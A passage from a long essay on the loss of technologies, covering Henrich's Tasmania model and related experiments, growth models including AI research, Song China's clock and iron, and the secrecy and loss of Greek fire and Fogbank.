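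The next generation all copy that expert. Their most common result is worse than the expert's by an amount α, and their results again have a spread of β. Because of the long upper tail, their average is slightly better than their most common result, so it falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the expert's lead minus this shortfall:

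Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger α makes decline more likely because copying loses more. A larger β has the opposite effect because when people make many different mistakes, some are improvements, and the next generation copies those.

Setting the change to zero gives the critical population, below which the skill declines:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7:

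| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 12,370 |

Henrich starts from an estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners for any one skill, or 800 if older people are also excluded. In his model, 1,000 learners can sustain a skill with a difficulty of up to about 7.5.

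For a skill with α = 8 and β = 1, the average skill level rises by 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.52 with 1,000. For an easier skill, with α = 6, the same drop in numbers only slows the improvement, from 2.87 to 1.48 per generation. So the model can explain how stone tools improved in Tasmania while other skills declined. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Krist Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve and got the same pattern, with a somewhat lower risk of loss.

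These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured α or β for a bone point or a fishing net, though Henrich hoped experimental archaeologists would. Nobody knows how many people shared skills before the sea rose, either. The model therefore shows that isolation could have caused losses, but not that Tasmania's population fell below the critical size for any particular tool.

In the equation, a skill that starts to decline also keeps declining indefinitely, by the same amount in every generation. To end the decline, Henrich assumes that people settle for a simpler technique that is easier to copy. Vaesen and colleagues think this is only one of several possible responses. Suppose a disease kills part of a village, and the survivors, now slightly worse at using nets, catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. They might practise more or trade with their neighbours. They might also do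 nothing, since there are fewer people to feed.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent, population size would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper already covered this. If people copy the best expert only a fraction p of the time, and otherwise copy their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows the change but leaves the critical population the same, unless p is zero.

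The reply is correct, and a slow decline would fit the bone tools, which took several thousand years to disappear. The reply depends on people sometimes learning from others besides their parents, and there is reasonable evidence that they do. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people also learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

### Arrowheads, knots and paper planes

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a test of the model's predictions that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. They divided 366 male student volunteers into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds. The larger groups developed more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

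Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, re-analysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The choice of measure matters because the best of 16 drawings will usually beat the best of two even if nobody has learned from anyone else. A better top design from a larger group is therefore weak evidence of better learning.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues varied the number of teachers each learner had. In their first experiment, beginners learned to use an image editor, and each new "generation" of participants learned from the one before. Performance improved over ten generations when participants could study the work of five predecessors, but not when they could study only one. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie difficult knots. Later generations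 lost the skill in both conditions, but faster with one teacher than with five. This is the best experimental evidence for Henrich's mechanism, because the participants started with a hard skill and then lost it. However, the one-teacher condition does not match Tasmania, where even a group of 800 would have given a learner more than one person to watch.

Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. Of these groups, only those who saw one design improved their flight distances over the generations, and they improved about as much as people working alone. The others had better planes to copy but didn't benefit, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

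Sharing everything can also make a group settle too early on one approach. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to develop a virtual medicine by combining three ingredients at a time. Each participant had 72 attempts. A good combination unlocked a new ingredient, and the task had two separate lines of discovery, A and B. To get beyond the third level, a group needed the third-level ingredients from both lines.

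In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's medicines after every attempt. The partially connected groups were split into three pairs, and people occasionally moved between pairs.

| Third-level ingredients found | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they found their best medicine after only 35 attempts and never improved on it. Once one line of discovery was ahead, nobody had a reason to explore the other. The partially connected groups explored both, and every group that found both third-level ingredients combined them.

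Derex and Boyd made each discovery easy to copy, so participants could not lose a skill through bad copying. They expect that outside the laboratory, very isolated groups would lose more skills and an intermediate amount of contact would work best. Together, the experiments suggest that population size matters less than Henrich's equation implies, and that it matters a lot who learns from whom and how hard the skill is to copy.

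### Population against risk

If population size determines how complex a society's technology is, larger societies should have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this while accounting for at least one other possible cause. Two found an effect of population, one among ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and one among 45 food-producing groups around the world. The other six found none, and in four of them tool complexity was correlated only with environmental risk.

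The argument from risk is that people make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation. An extra part, such as a barb that keeps a wounded seal from escaping, takes time to make but is worth more when food is scarce. Dwight Read, an anthropologist who has criticised Henrich's model for two decades, favours this explanation. In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019), Read and Claes Andersson argue that the model works as Henrich claims only if the most skilled people are implausibly skilled. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read argues that the model contradicts what anthropologists know about hunter-gatherers.

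Henrich best answers the argument from risk by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Its people lived in a similar wet, windy climate and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. But they had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good, though Tierra del Fuego is about 10 degrees farther south, so the risks there may have been greater.

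The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia, also had little contact with the mainland. By one count of parts, their food-getting tools were as simple as the Tasmanians'. There were about 5,500 Tiwi, so this fits Henrich's theory. However, foragers in the tropics tend to have simpler tools than foragers in temperate climates, so climate could be part of the reason.

The Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, are a more convincing case of loss than Tasmania, where it is uncertain whether most of the missing tools ever existed. The first settlers of the Torres Islands must have arrived in seaworthy boats. By the early twentieth century, people there had only bamboo rafts, too flimsy for fishing or for reaching other island groups, even though the islands still had the materials to build better boats.

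Henrich and colleagues say that many of the studies with negative results measured the wrong population. The model depends on the number of people who share what they know, which can be much larger than a single group. A band of 50 hunters who regularly meet their neighbours may be learning from thousands of people, so the band's size is a poor measure of that number. This is a fair criticism, but it makes the theory hard to test. Unless researchers can measure contact between groups independently, defenders of the theory can explain away any negative result by assuming more contact than anyone recorded.

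The evidence is stronger for farmers and herders than for hunter-gatherers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools, even after allowing for the risk of losing food supplies. Mark Collard also criticized Henrich in the 2016 paper, so this result does not come from a committed supporter. One explanation is that farming groups are more self-contained, so a census would better reflect how many people learn from one another.

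Larger farming societies can also support specialists, which could explain the correlation between population and tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect. A full-time blacksmith has more time to practise than someone who also farms and hunts, and can therefore learn harder techniques. Ward-Perkins gives a similar explanation for Britain's loss of its professional potters, who needed enough customers to make a living.

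Henrich's theory remains unproven for Tasmania. Henrich and colleagues left the archaeological criticisms for a separate paper and said that little depends on this one example. That is reasonable for a general theory of learning, but Tasmania is its most famous example, and bone points, the one loss that everyone accepts, were probably too simple to fit a theory about losing complex skills.

### More people, faster progress

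The same reasoning suggests that large populations should invent more. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a feedback loop in which better technology supports more people, who then improve the technology further. The economist Michael Kremer had already built a simple growth model of this feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

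Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea and that everyone can then use it. Technology, A, therefore grows at a rate proportional to the population, P:

(growth rate of A) = g × P

Here g is the contribution of each person. For most of history, most people lived close to subsistence, so better technology increased the population rather than incomes. The population's growth rate is then also proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250. World population did grow faster as it got larger until the 1960s. Growth then began to slow, mainly because people in developing countries, especially in Asia and Latin America, were having fewer children.

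Kremer also used the rising seas at the end of the ice age as a natural experiment. The seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island north-east of Tasmania. People in all five places started with similar technology, but the larger regions had room for more people, so they should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas and then Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before.

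Tasmania fits this pattern less well. Its 4,000 people lived on 67,800 square kilometres, or about 0.06 people per square kilometre. That is roughly twice the density Kremer gave for mainland Australia, much of which is desert. Land quality clearly affects density too, and its effect is hard to separate from that of population with only five regions. The Old World also had far more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

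Kremer and Henrich disagree about how much a larger population helps. Increasing the population from 1,000 to a million makes technology grow 1,000 times as fast in Kremer's model. In Henrich's, it adds only 6.9β to the improvement in each generation, because the effect is logarithmic. Small populations can lose skills in Henrich's model, but in Kremer's they only progress more slowly.

Growth models apply the same reasoning to AI systems that do research. Kremer's feedback broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer, but a company with more money can buy computing power and run more AI researchers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In some versions, fully automating research makes growth accelerate without limit, while in others, a few essential tasks that are hard to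 improve hold growth back.

The outcome also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. According to A Happier World's script on stagnation, each doubling of technology takes an estimated four times as much research effort as the last. If each doubling also multiplies research effort per year by k, the next doubling takes 4/k times as long. If k is 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows even though research effort is growing. If k is 4, the pace is steady, and if k is 8, each doubling takes half as long. The figure of four is for technology in general and could be quite different for AI research.

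These models usually count AI researchers as if each one added something new. But in Henrich's equation, a larger group has a better expert to copy only if its members' results vary. A company can copy a model exactly, which makes α zero, but if all the copies try the same things, β is also zero and the equation gives no improvement, however many copies the company runs. Companies can avoid this by giving the copies different data, instructions or experiments.

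## Song China: invention under a single state

China had about twice as many people as Europe until about 1300. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279) it also had gunpowder, printing, the magnetic compass and probably the highest crop yields in the world. If larger populations make faster progress, China should have kept its lead over Europe. Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why China had been so far ahead and why it later fell behind.

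*The Needham Puzzle* (Lin 1995) cites a list of 68 major farm implements that appeared in China between 221 BC and modern times. Of these, 35 appeared between 961 and 1279 but only four between 1369 and 1644, a fall from about 11 per century to 1.5. The list gives only a rough idea of the slowdown, because it doesn't account for how good each tool was and depends on which tools writers described. But it covers eighteen centuries, which makes it a better record of a trend than anything that survives for Greek gearing.

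China's case is also different because its institutions never collapsed permanently. Dynasties fell, but the state kept its officials, libraries and printed books, so some historians suspect that the state itself caused the stagnation.

### The clock tower at Kaifeng

In 1077 the Song court sent Su Song, a senior official, to the neighbouring Liao empire to congratulate its emperor on his birthday, which fell on the winter solstice. The two states' calendars disagreed by a day. Su Song reported that the Liao calendar was more accurate, and the Song government punished its astronomers. When the court ordered Su Song to build a new astronomical clock in 1086, it probably wanted to improve the calendar and to outdo the Liao.

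According to *Astronomical Clock of Su Song (1020-1101)* (Nothaft, 2019), the clock filled a wooden tower about 12 metres tall. Bronze rings on the roof turned to follow the sky and were used to measure the positions of stars. A globe of the heavens revolved in the room below. At the front, wooden figures came out of small doors to ring bells, beat drums and hold up tablets showing the time.

A wheel with 36 scoops around its rim drove all of this. Water ran into one scoop at a steady rate from a tank kept at a constant water level, while a lever held the wheel still. Once the scoop was heavy enough, it tipped a balance, which pulled a chain that lifted the lever. The wheel moved on by one scoop, and the lever caught it again. This is an escapement, a device that releases power in equal steps. Price, who helped translate Su Song's book in the 1950s, placed it halfway between a plain water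 clock and the mechanical escapements of medieval Europe. Its accuracy still depended partly on the flow of water, and in winter attendants lit braziers inside such machines to stop them freezing.

Before Su Song, the monk Yi Xing and the official Liang Lingzan had built a clock with this type of escapement in 725, and Zhang Sixun had built another in 976, using mercury because it does not freeze. But Su Song wrote that after Zhang's death nobody could reproduce his machine, so the skill had already lapsed at least once.

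Court politics nearly led to the clock's destruction within a few years. Rollins College's *An instrument to interpret the "Will of Heaven"* quotes a writer of 1140 on a minister who proposed in 1094 to destroy the clock because it belonged to the previous reign period. An official at the imperial library objected, and the clock survived.

In 1127 the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria who had founded the Jin dynasty, captured the Song capital, Kaifeng. They took Su Song's clock tower apart and carried it to what is now Beijing, but according to most accounts they could not put it back together. The Song court fled south and ordered Su Song's son, Su Xie, to build a replacement. Su Xie had a team of experts and his father's book, with dozens of detailed drawings, but he failed. According to INCOIS's *The water clock of 1088*, he found that key sections were missing and believed his father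 had left them out to protect the design.

The missing sections may have been left out to keep them secret, or because every craftsman on the original project already knew what belonged in them. By the time Su Xie tried and failed to rebuild the machine, Su Song, who died in 1101, was gone, and at least 35 years had passed since the bronze founders did their work. Either way, this is loss in the strict sense, even though the book survived and printers later reissued it. Revolution's *Past Masters* describes a full-size working replica that modern engineers built in Suwa, Japan, but they could fill the gaps with nine more centuries of mechanical knowledge.

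Chinese clockmaking continued into the fourteenth century. The astronomer Guo Shoujing made a water-driven clock with moving figures for the Mongol court in the 1270s, and about a century later Zhan Xiyuan built a clock driven by falling sand. Guo's clock contradicts the claim in Zhang (2020), *Transfer of European Clock-Making Technology into China*, that nobody in China built water-driven clocks after the twelfth century. However, when Jesuit missionaries brought European clocks in the 1580s, Chinese scholars saw the devices as entirely new and named them "self-sounding bells".

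Later clockmaking suggests that Chinese craftsmen had not lost the ability to do such work. In 1583 the Jesuits brought a clockmaker from Macao, and by 1584 he had made a clock with two local craftsmen. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Suzhou alone had 30 clock workshops. Zhang adds that these makers mostly copied their models and seldom improved on them, which he blames on their lack of theoretical training and of contact with European makers.

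Su Song's clock had only one customer, the emperor. If an emperor neglected it or lost it to an invader, no town or merchant would order another. European clockmakers, however, sold to many kinds of buyer.

### How much iron did the Song make?

Textbooks often credit the Song with making about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, a figure that comes from Robert Hartwell, an American historian who studied the industry in the 1960s. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a Columbia University teaching resource, calls this output a sixfold increase since 800 and notes that the army was a large buyer.

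Nobody at the time recorded how much iron the furnaces made, so Hartwell worked from the government's accounts, which list the quota of iron each district had to deliver to the state. In 1078 the quotas totalled 5,501,097 jin, or about 3,300 tonnes. Hartwell took them to be a 10% tax paid in iron, which would imply an output of about 33,000 tonnes. Roughly three quarters of the total estimate must therefore be iron that the quotas did not cover.

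Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, and others have criticised this calculation. It depends heavily on the assumed tax rate. If the state took a fifth of the iron produced, the same quotas would imply an output of only 16,500 tonnes. If officials bought some of the iron or ran some of the furnaces, the quotas would reveal little about total output. The growth since 800 is no more certain, because the recorded amounts could have risen even if the government was only collecting more of the iron produced. The Song iron industry was clearly very large for its time, but the estimate of its output could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

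The furnaces themselves are better evidence about technical progress. *Chinese blast furnaces from the 10th to the 14th century* (Wagner, 2003) finds that ironmasters of this period widely used water power to blow air into their furnaces and began to replace charcoal with coal and coke. They also made the last major advances in Chinese blast furnace design, and some of their furnaces resemble ones still in use in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Chinese smelters went on making iron for centuries, but furnace design had plateaued.

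War probably disrupted the iron industry but does not explain the plateau. Two northern districts, Cizhou and Xingzhou, owed three quarters of the 1078 iron quotas, so the Song state lost most of this supply when the Jurchens conquered them. But the Jurchens wanted iron too, and they ruled the region where the furnaces stood for the next hundred years.

### The end of the treasure voyages

The Ming government deliberately gave up a technology that worked. Between 1405 and 1433 it sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. Some of the fleets carried more than 27,000 people. The Yongle emperor ordered the first six voyages. His successor suspended them in 1424, a later emperor allowed one more, and then the court stopped them for good.

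The reasons were political and financial. The fleets were expensive, and many scholar-officials disliked them, partly because the palace eunuchs, their rivals at court, ran them. The government also had to defend its northern border against the Mongols, and it no longer needed to send grain north by sea once workers had repaired the Grand Canal.

Chinese shipwrights kept the ability to build ocean-going ships but lost the knowledge of how to build the very largest ones. The Ming government banned private overseas trade for long periods, but smugglers kept trading, and after officials relaxed the ban in 1567, Chinese merchants sailed regularly to Manila and other Asian ports. An official who wrote a history of the Nanjing shipyard in 1553 found that the plans for the largest ships were gone. Historians still disagree about how big those ships were. The official Ming history lists the biggest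 at more than 120 metres long, but many naval experts doubt that a wooden hull of that length would have survived heavy seas.

A refusal by one ruler was less final in Europe, where Columbus took his plan to Castile after the king of Portugal turned it down. China had only one emperor, so Zheng He's captains had no other ruler to ask when the court stopped their voyages.

### Conquest and cheap labour

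Historians who blame the slowdown on war point to China's conquerors. The Jurchens took the north in the 1120s, the Mongols took the rest by 1279, and the Manchus conquered the country in the seventeenth century. The economic historian Eric Jones argued that the Manchus imposed a command hierarchy on Chinese farming and so held back investment and the growth of markets. Lin replies that invention had already slowed under the Ming, whose rulers were Chinese.

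This is a good answer to Jones, but it does not deal with the earlier invasions. China's recorded population fell from 121 million in 1109 to 60 million in 1391. If larger populations invent more, as Lin himself argues, halving the population should have slowed invention. Conquest may therefore explain why invention slowed in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, but not why it stayed slow after the population recovered.

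Mark Elvin, a historian of China, proposed in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) that China fell into a "high-level equilibrium trap". Good farming and early marriage produced a large population, but farmers could not clear much more land. Labour became cheap while land, materials and capital became expensive, so few people had a reason to buy labour-saving machines. The rural population also ate nearly everything it grew, so little remained to invest in industry. European farming had been less efficient and still had room to improve.

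The argument resembles the one about Roman slaves, except that free labour was cheap because there was so much of it. It also has a testable consequence, that labour-saving invention should rise and fall with the amount of land per person. Lin gives these figures (a mu is roughly a fifteenth of a hectare):

| Date | Population (millions) | Farmland per person (mu) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1100 | 121 | 5.5 |
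| 1390s | 60 | 8.7 |
| About 1590 | 200 | 4.0 |
| About 1660 | 72 | 7.9 |
| About 1780 | 268 | 3.3 |
| Mid- to late 1800s | 426 | 2.7 |

At the end of the fourteenth century, China had over 50% more land per person than at the height of Song invention. This should have made labour scarcer and machines more attractive, yet hardly any new farm tools appeared. Lin also cites a 1920s survey in which Chinese farmers had, on average, only six weeks a year without field work, so a machine that saved labour at harvest would still have been useful. In 1933, the income left over after essential consumption was an estimated 31% of net domestic product, far more than industrial investment would have required.

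These figures rule out Elvin's trap as the cause of the slowdown after 1300. They are much weaker evidence against it as an explanation of why China did not industrialise around 1800, when each person had only about 3 mu of land. The evidence on surplus income is also weak for that period, because it comes from 1933, when China already had railways and modern factories.

### Examinations and experiments

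Lin offers a different explanation, which begins with how people invent. Before modern science, most inventions came from farmers and craftsmen who happened on a better method while working. Each attempt is like a random draw from a range of possible techniques, and it counts as an invention only if it beats the best technique already in use. If one attempt has a probability q of doing so, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

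1 − (1 − q)^n

A large population makes more attempts, which would explain China's early lead. But every success raises the standard that the next attempt must beat, so q falls. Suppose q starts at one in a million. A million attempts then give a 63% chance of an improvement, and two million give 86%. If q drops to one in ten million, the chances fall to about 10% and 18%, and doubling the number of attempts no longer helps much. (The figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured q.)

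Experiments let one inventor make thousands of attempts in a year. But in Lin's model, experiments alone would have given Europe a single burst of invention like China's, and then a similar slowdown. Europe avoided that slowdown because science kept improving the range of techniques inventors drew from. This is close to what Joel Mokyr calls a wider epistemic base, meaning a better understanding of why techniques work.

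Lin blames the civil service examinations for China's lack of a scientific revolution. A government post was the best career in China, and to get one, candidates first had to memorise Confucian classics containing 431,286 characters. This took about six years at 200 characters a day, and candidates then had to read commentaries several times as long. Clever young men therefore had little reason to study mathematics or do experiments before the examinations, and as officials they had little time for either.

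The examinations were already several centuries old when Song invention peaked, and Su Song had excelled in them. This is consistent with Lin's theory, because craftsmen and farmers did not need examinations to improve a plough. But it means that the examinations did not cause the slowdown. In Lin's model, invention slowed because the easy improvements ran out, and the examinations only help explain why it did not pick up again. Lin also does not count how many talented people the examinations diverted, or how many the Church and the law diverted in Europe.

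### One state or many

Needham, Mokyr and others have put more weight on politics. Needham thought that China's bureaucracy first helped science, then held back the merchants who might have linked scholarship to craft. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that the Chinese state sponsored much of the country's early innovation, and that when it lost interest, no one took its place. Europe's many states competed for talent, while its scholars shared ideas across borders. Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, argues in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) that China was most inventive when it was politically divided, above all between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and reunification in 589. Huang thinks the examinations then strengthened the state by absorbing the people who might otherwise have challenged it.

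The clock and the treasure fleets fit this explanation well, because both depended entirely on one court. The Song farm tools fit less well, because they peaked long after reunification. But the Song emperors never ruled all of China and always had armed rivals on their borders. One reason they built the clock was rivalry with the Liao, whose calendar could embarrass the Song court. The Ming also faced dangerous enemies, but none that challenged them in this way.

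Lin doubts that the state could suppress new ideas so thoroughly. European scientists also faced religious courts. In China, the philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) contradicted official doctrine by teaching that all people were fundamentally equal. The court banned his teaching three times, but his followers founded hundreds of private academies. Dissent was therefore possible, though a philosophical school needs much less money than an observatory or a fleet.

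The historian R. Bin Wong notes that Needham did not base his broad claims about Chinese politics on the kind of research he devoted to science and technology. The comparison also has only two cases, Europe and China, which differed in coal, colonies, geography and much else.

Some historians reject the puzzle altogether. Education About Asia calls the focus on why Chinese science "failed" to become modern science "historiographically misguided", because it treats Europe's path as the normal one. In On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, the economic historian Ma says living standards in imperial China were flat, not falling, and thinks economies everywhere differed fairly little before the industrial revolution.

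Chinese farming kept changing. In the figures above, the population grew about sevenfold between the 1390s and the nineteenth century, while farmland little more than doubled. Unless people were eating far less, food output per unit of land must have roughly tripled. Some of the increase came from extra labour and from American crops such as maize and sweet potatoes, and the count in the 1390s may have missed many people. Even so, "stagnation" is a poor description of an economy that could feed several times as many people.

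The objection is right about Chinese society as a whole and about the danger of treating Europe as the standard. But it doesn't disprove the slowdown, because the comparison between Song and Ming farm tools doesn't involve Europe.

### Frey's theory of how progress ends

In *How Progress Ends*, Frey (2025), an economist and historian at Oxford, uses Song China as one example of his argument that a society needs different institutions at different stages of a technology. When nobody knows what will work, many independent people should try different things. Once a promising method exists, a large, centrally controlled organisation can spread it and make it cheaper. Frey argues that progress ends when a society keeps the institutions that suited the previous stage.

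In this account, China's rulers centralised power to tax and fight, and so suppressed experiments from below, while dissenters in divided Europe could move to another country. The Soviet Union grew quickly by copying and enlarging known industries, then stalled when it had to find new ones. Frey also names the Dutch Republic and Victorian Britain as leaders that lost their advantage. Derex and Boyd's medicine experiment gives the idea some support, because the partially connected groups made more progress.

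Frey does not think AI will rescue the United States and China from slower growth. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he expects a "productivity plateau" and cites the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), François Chollet's set of visual puzzles for testing how well machines learn unfamiliar tasks. Language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024, but their ARC scores stayed near zero, and one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models scored only about 5%. Frey takes this as a sign that AI handles familiar patterns well but still depends on people to explore. How much AI contributes will therefore depend on whether institutions keep research open and competitive.

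The ARC evidence was out of date before the book appeared. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the same test. The improvement came from training models to reason at length before answering rather than simply making them larger, which fits Frey's view that progress needs new ideas. But it undermines the claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems. Even if Frey is right about productivity, flat productivity would not mean that AI capability had plateaued.

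The book's critics object from opposite political directions. The *Claremont Review of Books* reviewer thinks Frey trusts governments too much and relies on inflated communist statistics for the early growth of the Soviet Union and China. The reviewer also argues that progress looks much faster if economists measure how long people must work to buy things. Jewell, in *Book Review*, thinks Frey romanticises small firms. Google, for example, grew with the help of wealthy investors and by buying other companies.

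Jewell's best counterexample is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and its protected income paid for decades of research that opened up new technologies. On Frey's theory, such an organisation should have been good at extending the telephone network but poor at exploring. Frey could reply that Bell Labs was decentralised internally because it gave its scientists unusual freedom. But if a monopoly can count as decentralised whenever it invents something, the theory becomes very hard to test.

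Frey's theory is also difficult to use for forecasting. Historians can decide in hindsight when a technology passed from exploration to scaling, but AI companies are doing both at once, building larger data centres while searching for new training methods. We cannot use the theory to tell in advance when that mixture will become the wrong one, so we cannot use it to estimate the date or probability of a plateau.

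## Greek fire and Fogbank: secret processes that were forgotten

Su Song may have kept parts of his clock secret. The makers of Greek fire and Fogbank certainly kept their methods secret, and people later struggled to reproduce both materials. Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy fleets. Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The US government stopped making it around 1990 and had great difficulty starting again.

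Secrecy, the popular explanation for the loss of Greek fire, does make a technique easier to lose, because fewer people know it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Byzantines kept Greek fire secret for more than four centuries while still using it.

### A weapon with one owner

Theophanes, a Byzantine chronicler of the early ninth century, credits Greek fire to Kallinikos, a builder from Heliopolis in what is now Lebanon, who fled the Arab conquests and reached Constantinople in about 672. Theophanes says his "sea fire" burned the Arab ships and their crews. The dates don't quite fit, because Theophanes also describes Byzantine ships with fire-spraying tubes a couple of years before Kallinikos arrived. Either Theophanes confused the order of events or Kallinikos improved a weapon that already existed.

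Greek fire burned even on water. In 941 a small Byzantine force used it against a much larger fleet under Igor of Kiev, and many of Igor's men jumped into the sea to escape the flames.

Haldon (2006) reports in *‘Greek fire’ revisited* that historians now widely agree the main ingredient of Greek fire was petroleum. He finds no evidence of gunpowder in the western world before the fourteenth century, though some popular accounts still suggest it was the ingredient. Historians agree less about how ships delivered the fire. The historian Th. Korres argues that catapults threw containers of it.

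Haldon also tried to reconstruct the weapon. World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire* reports that the replica threw its flame 10 to 15 metres. This result is good evidence that a petroleum sprayer could have worked as the chronicles describe, but it can't confirm that the Byzantines made theirs the same way.

The best evidence that Greek fire was kept secret is a manual of government that the emperor Constantine VII wrote for his son in the tenth century. He wrote that foreigners must never receive the imperial regalia, a royal princess or Greek fire. He also told a story about an official who took a bribe to reveal the secret and was struck down by fire from heaven as he entered a church. The manual is good evidence of what the court wanted, but it doesn't show how many people knew the recipe.

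*What We Choose to Remember* (Krzyzanowski, 2025) repeats a common claim that the Byzantines divided the knowledge so thoroughly that nobody understood the whole weapon. In this account, the people who prepared the liquid didn't know how to use it, and the engineers who built the tubes didn't know the formula. The knowledge was probably divided to some extent whether or not they had a policy of secrecy, because the navy needed the liquid, equipment to heat and pressurize it, tubes, suitable ships and trained crews, and few people would have mastered all of that.

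Everything Everywhere's *The Secret of Greek Fire* says that the Bulgars captured a tube and some of the liquid in 812 but couldn't make it work, and that the Arabs captured a fireship in 827 but couldn't copy the recipe. The Arab failure is more telling because the Arabs had ships and good reason to want the weapon, while the Bulgars had almost no navy and so had little use for it.

### Recipe, oil or ships

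Anna Komnene, who wrote a history of her father's reign as emperor, describes the Byzantines using liquid fire in 1099 and 1108. Mentions become scarce after that. When the army of the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203 and 1204, the defenders sent burning ships drifting towards the Venetian fleet, but no account describes them spraying Greek fire.

Modern writers date the loss very differently. Krzyzanowski places it between the eighth and thirteenth centuries, although the earlier part of that range is impossible if Anna Komnene is right. Southern Cross University says the recipe was lost when the empire fell in 1453. Roland (2017), in *Secrecy, technology, and war*, studies the weapon's secrecy from 678 to 1204.

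Greek fire would have disappeared from the chronicles in much the same way whether the Byzantines had forgotten the recipe, run out of oil or lost the ships.

The best evidence about how Greek fire was lost concerns the ships. The Byzantine historian Niketas Choniates accused an admiral of selling off the navy's anchors, ropes and sails, and by 1203 the capital had only about 20 rotting vessels. Without a fleet, crews could not practise with the weapon, and the emperor had little reason to pay anyone to prepare the liquid.

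Losing access to suitable oil is another plausible cause. Constantine VII's manual lists sources of crude oil north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus, at or beyond the edge of Byzantine control. Haldon's replica needed a special crude oil, so an ordinary substitute may not have been good enough. In 1169 the emperor let Genoese merchants trade throughout the empire except at two northern places, one of them near known oil seeps. Some historians suspect he was protecting the supply. If so, the Byzantines still wanted the oil 61 years after Anna Komnene's last example.

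There is no direct evidence of when the recipe for Greek fire was lost. No known Byzantine source complains that anyone had forgotten it. Nobody has the recipe now, so it must have disappeared at some point, but that may well have happened after the Byzantine fleet was gone and the weapon had fallen out of use.

The idea behind Greek fire was also known in China, where a Song military handbook of 1044 describes a pump that sprayed burning petroleum. Flamethrowers still existed elsewhere after the Byzantines lost their own version.

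### The material nobody could make

Fogbank is a much better case for studying how people forget a process, because Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined it while many of the people involved were still at work (GAO, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2009).

A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. It closed in the 1990s, and contractors later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant for test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank. By then almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and they had kept few records.

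The NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute material, but it carried out all three parts badly. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for learning the process. The pilot plant lost its funding in 2003 and got some back only in 2004. The NNSA dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank and partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

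In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

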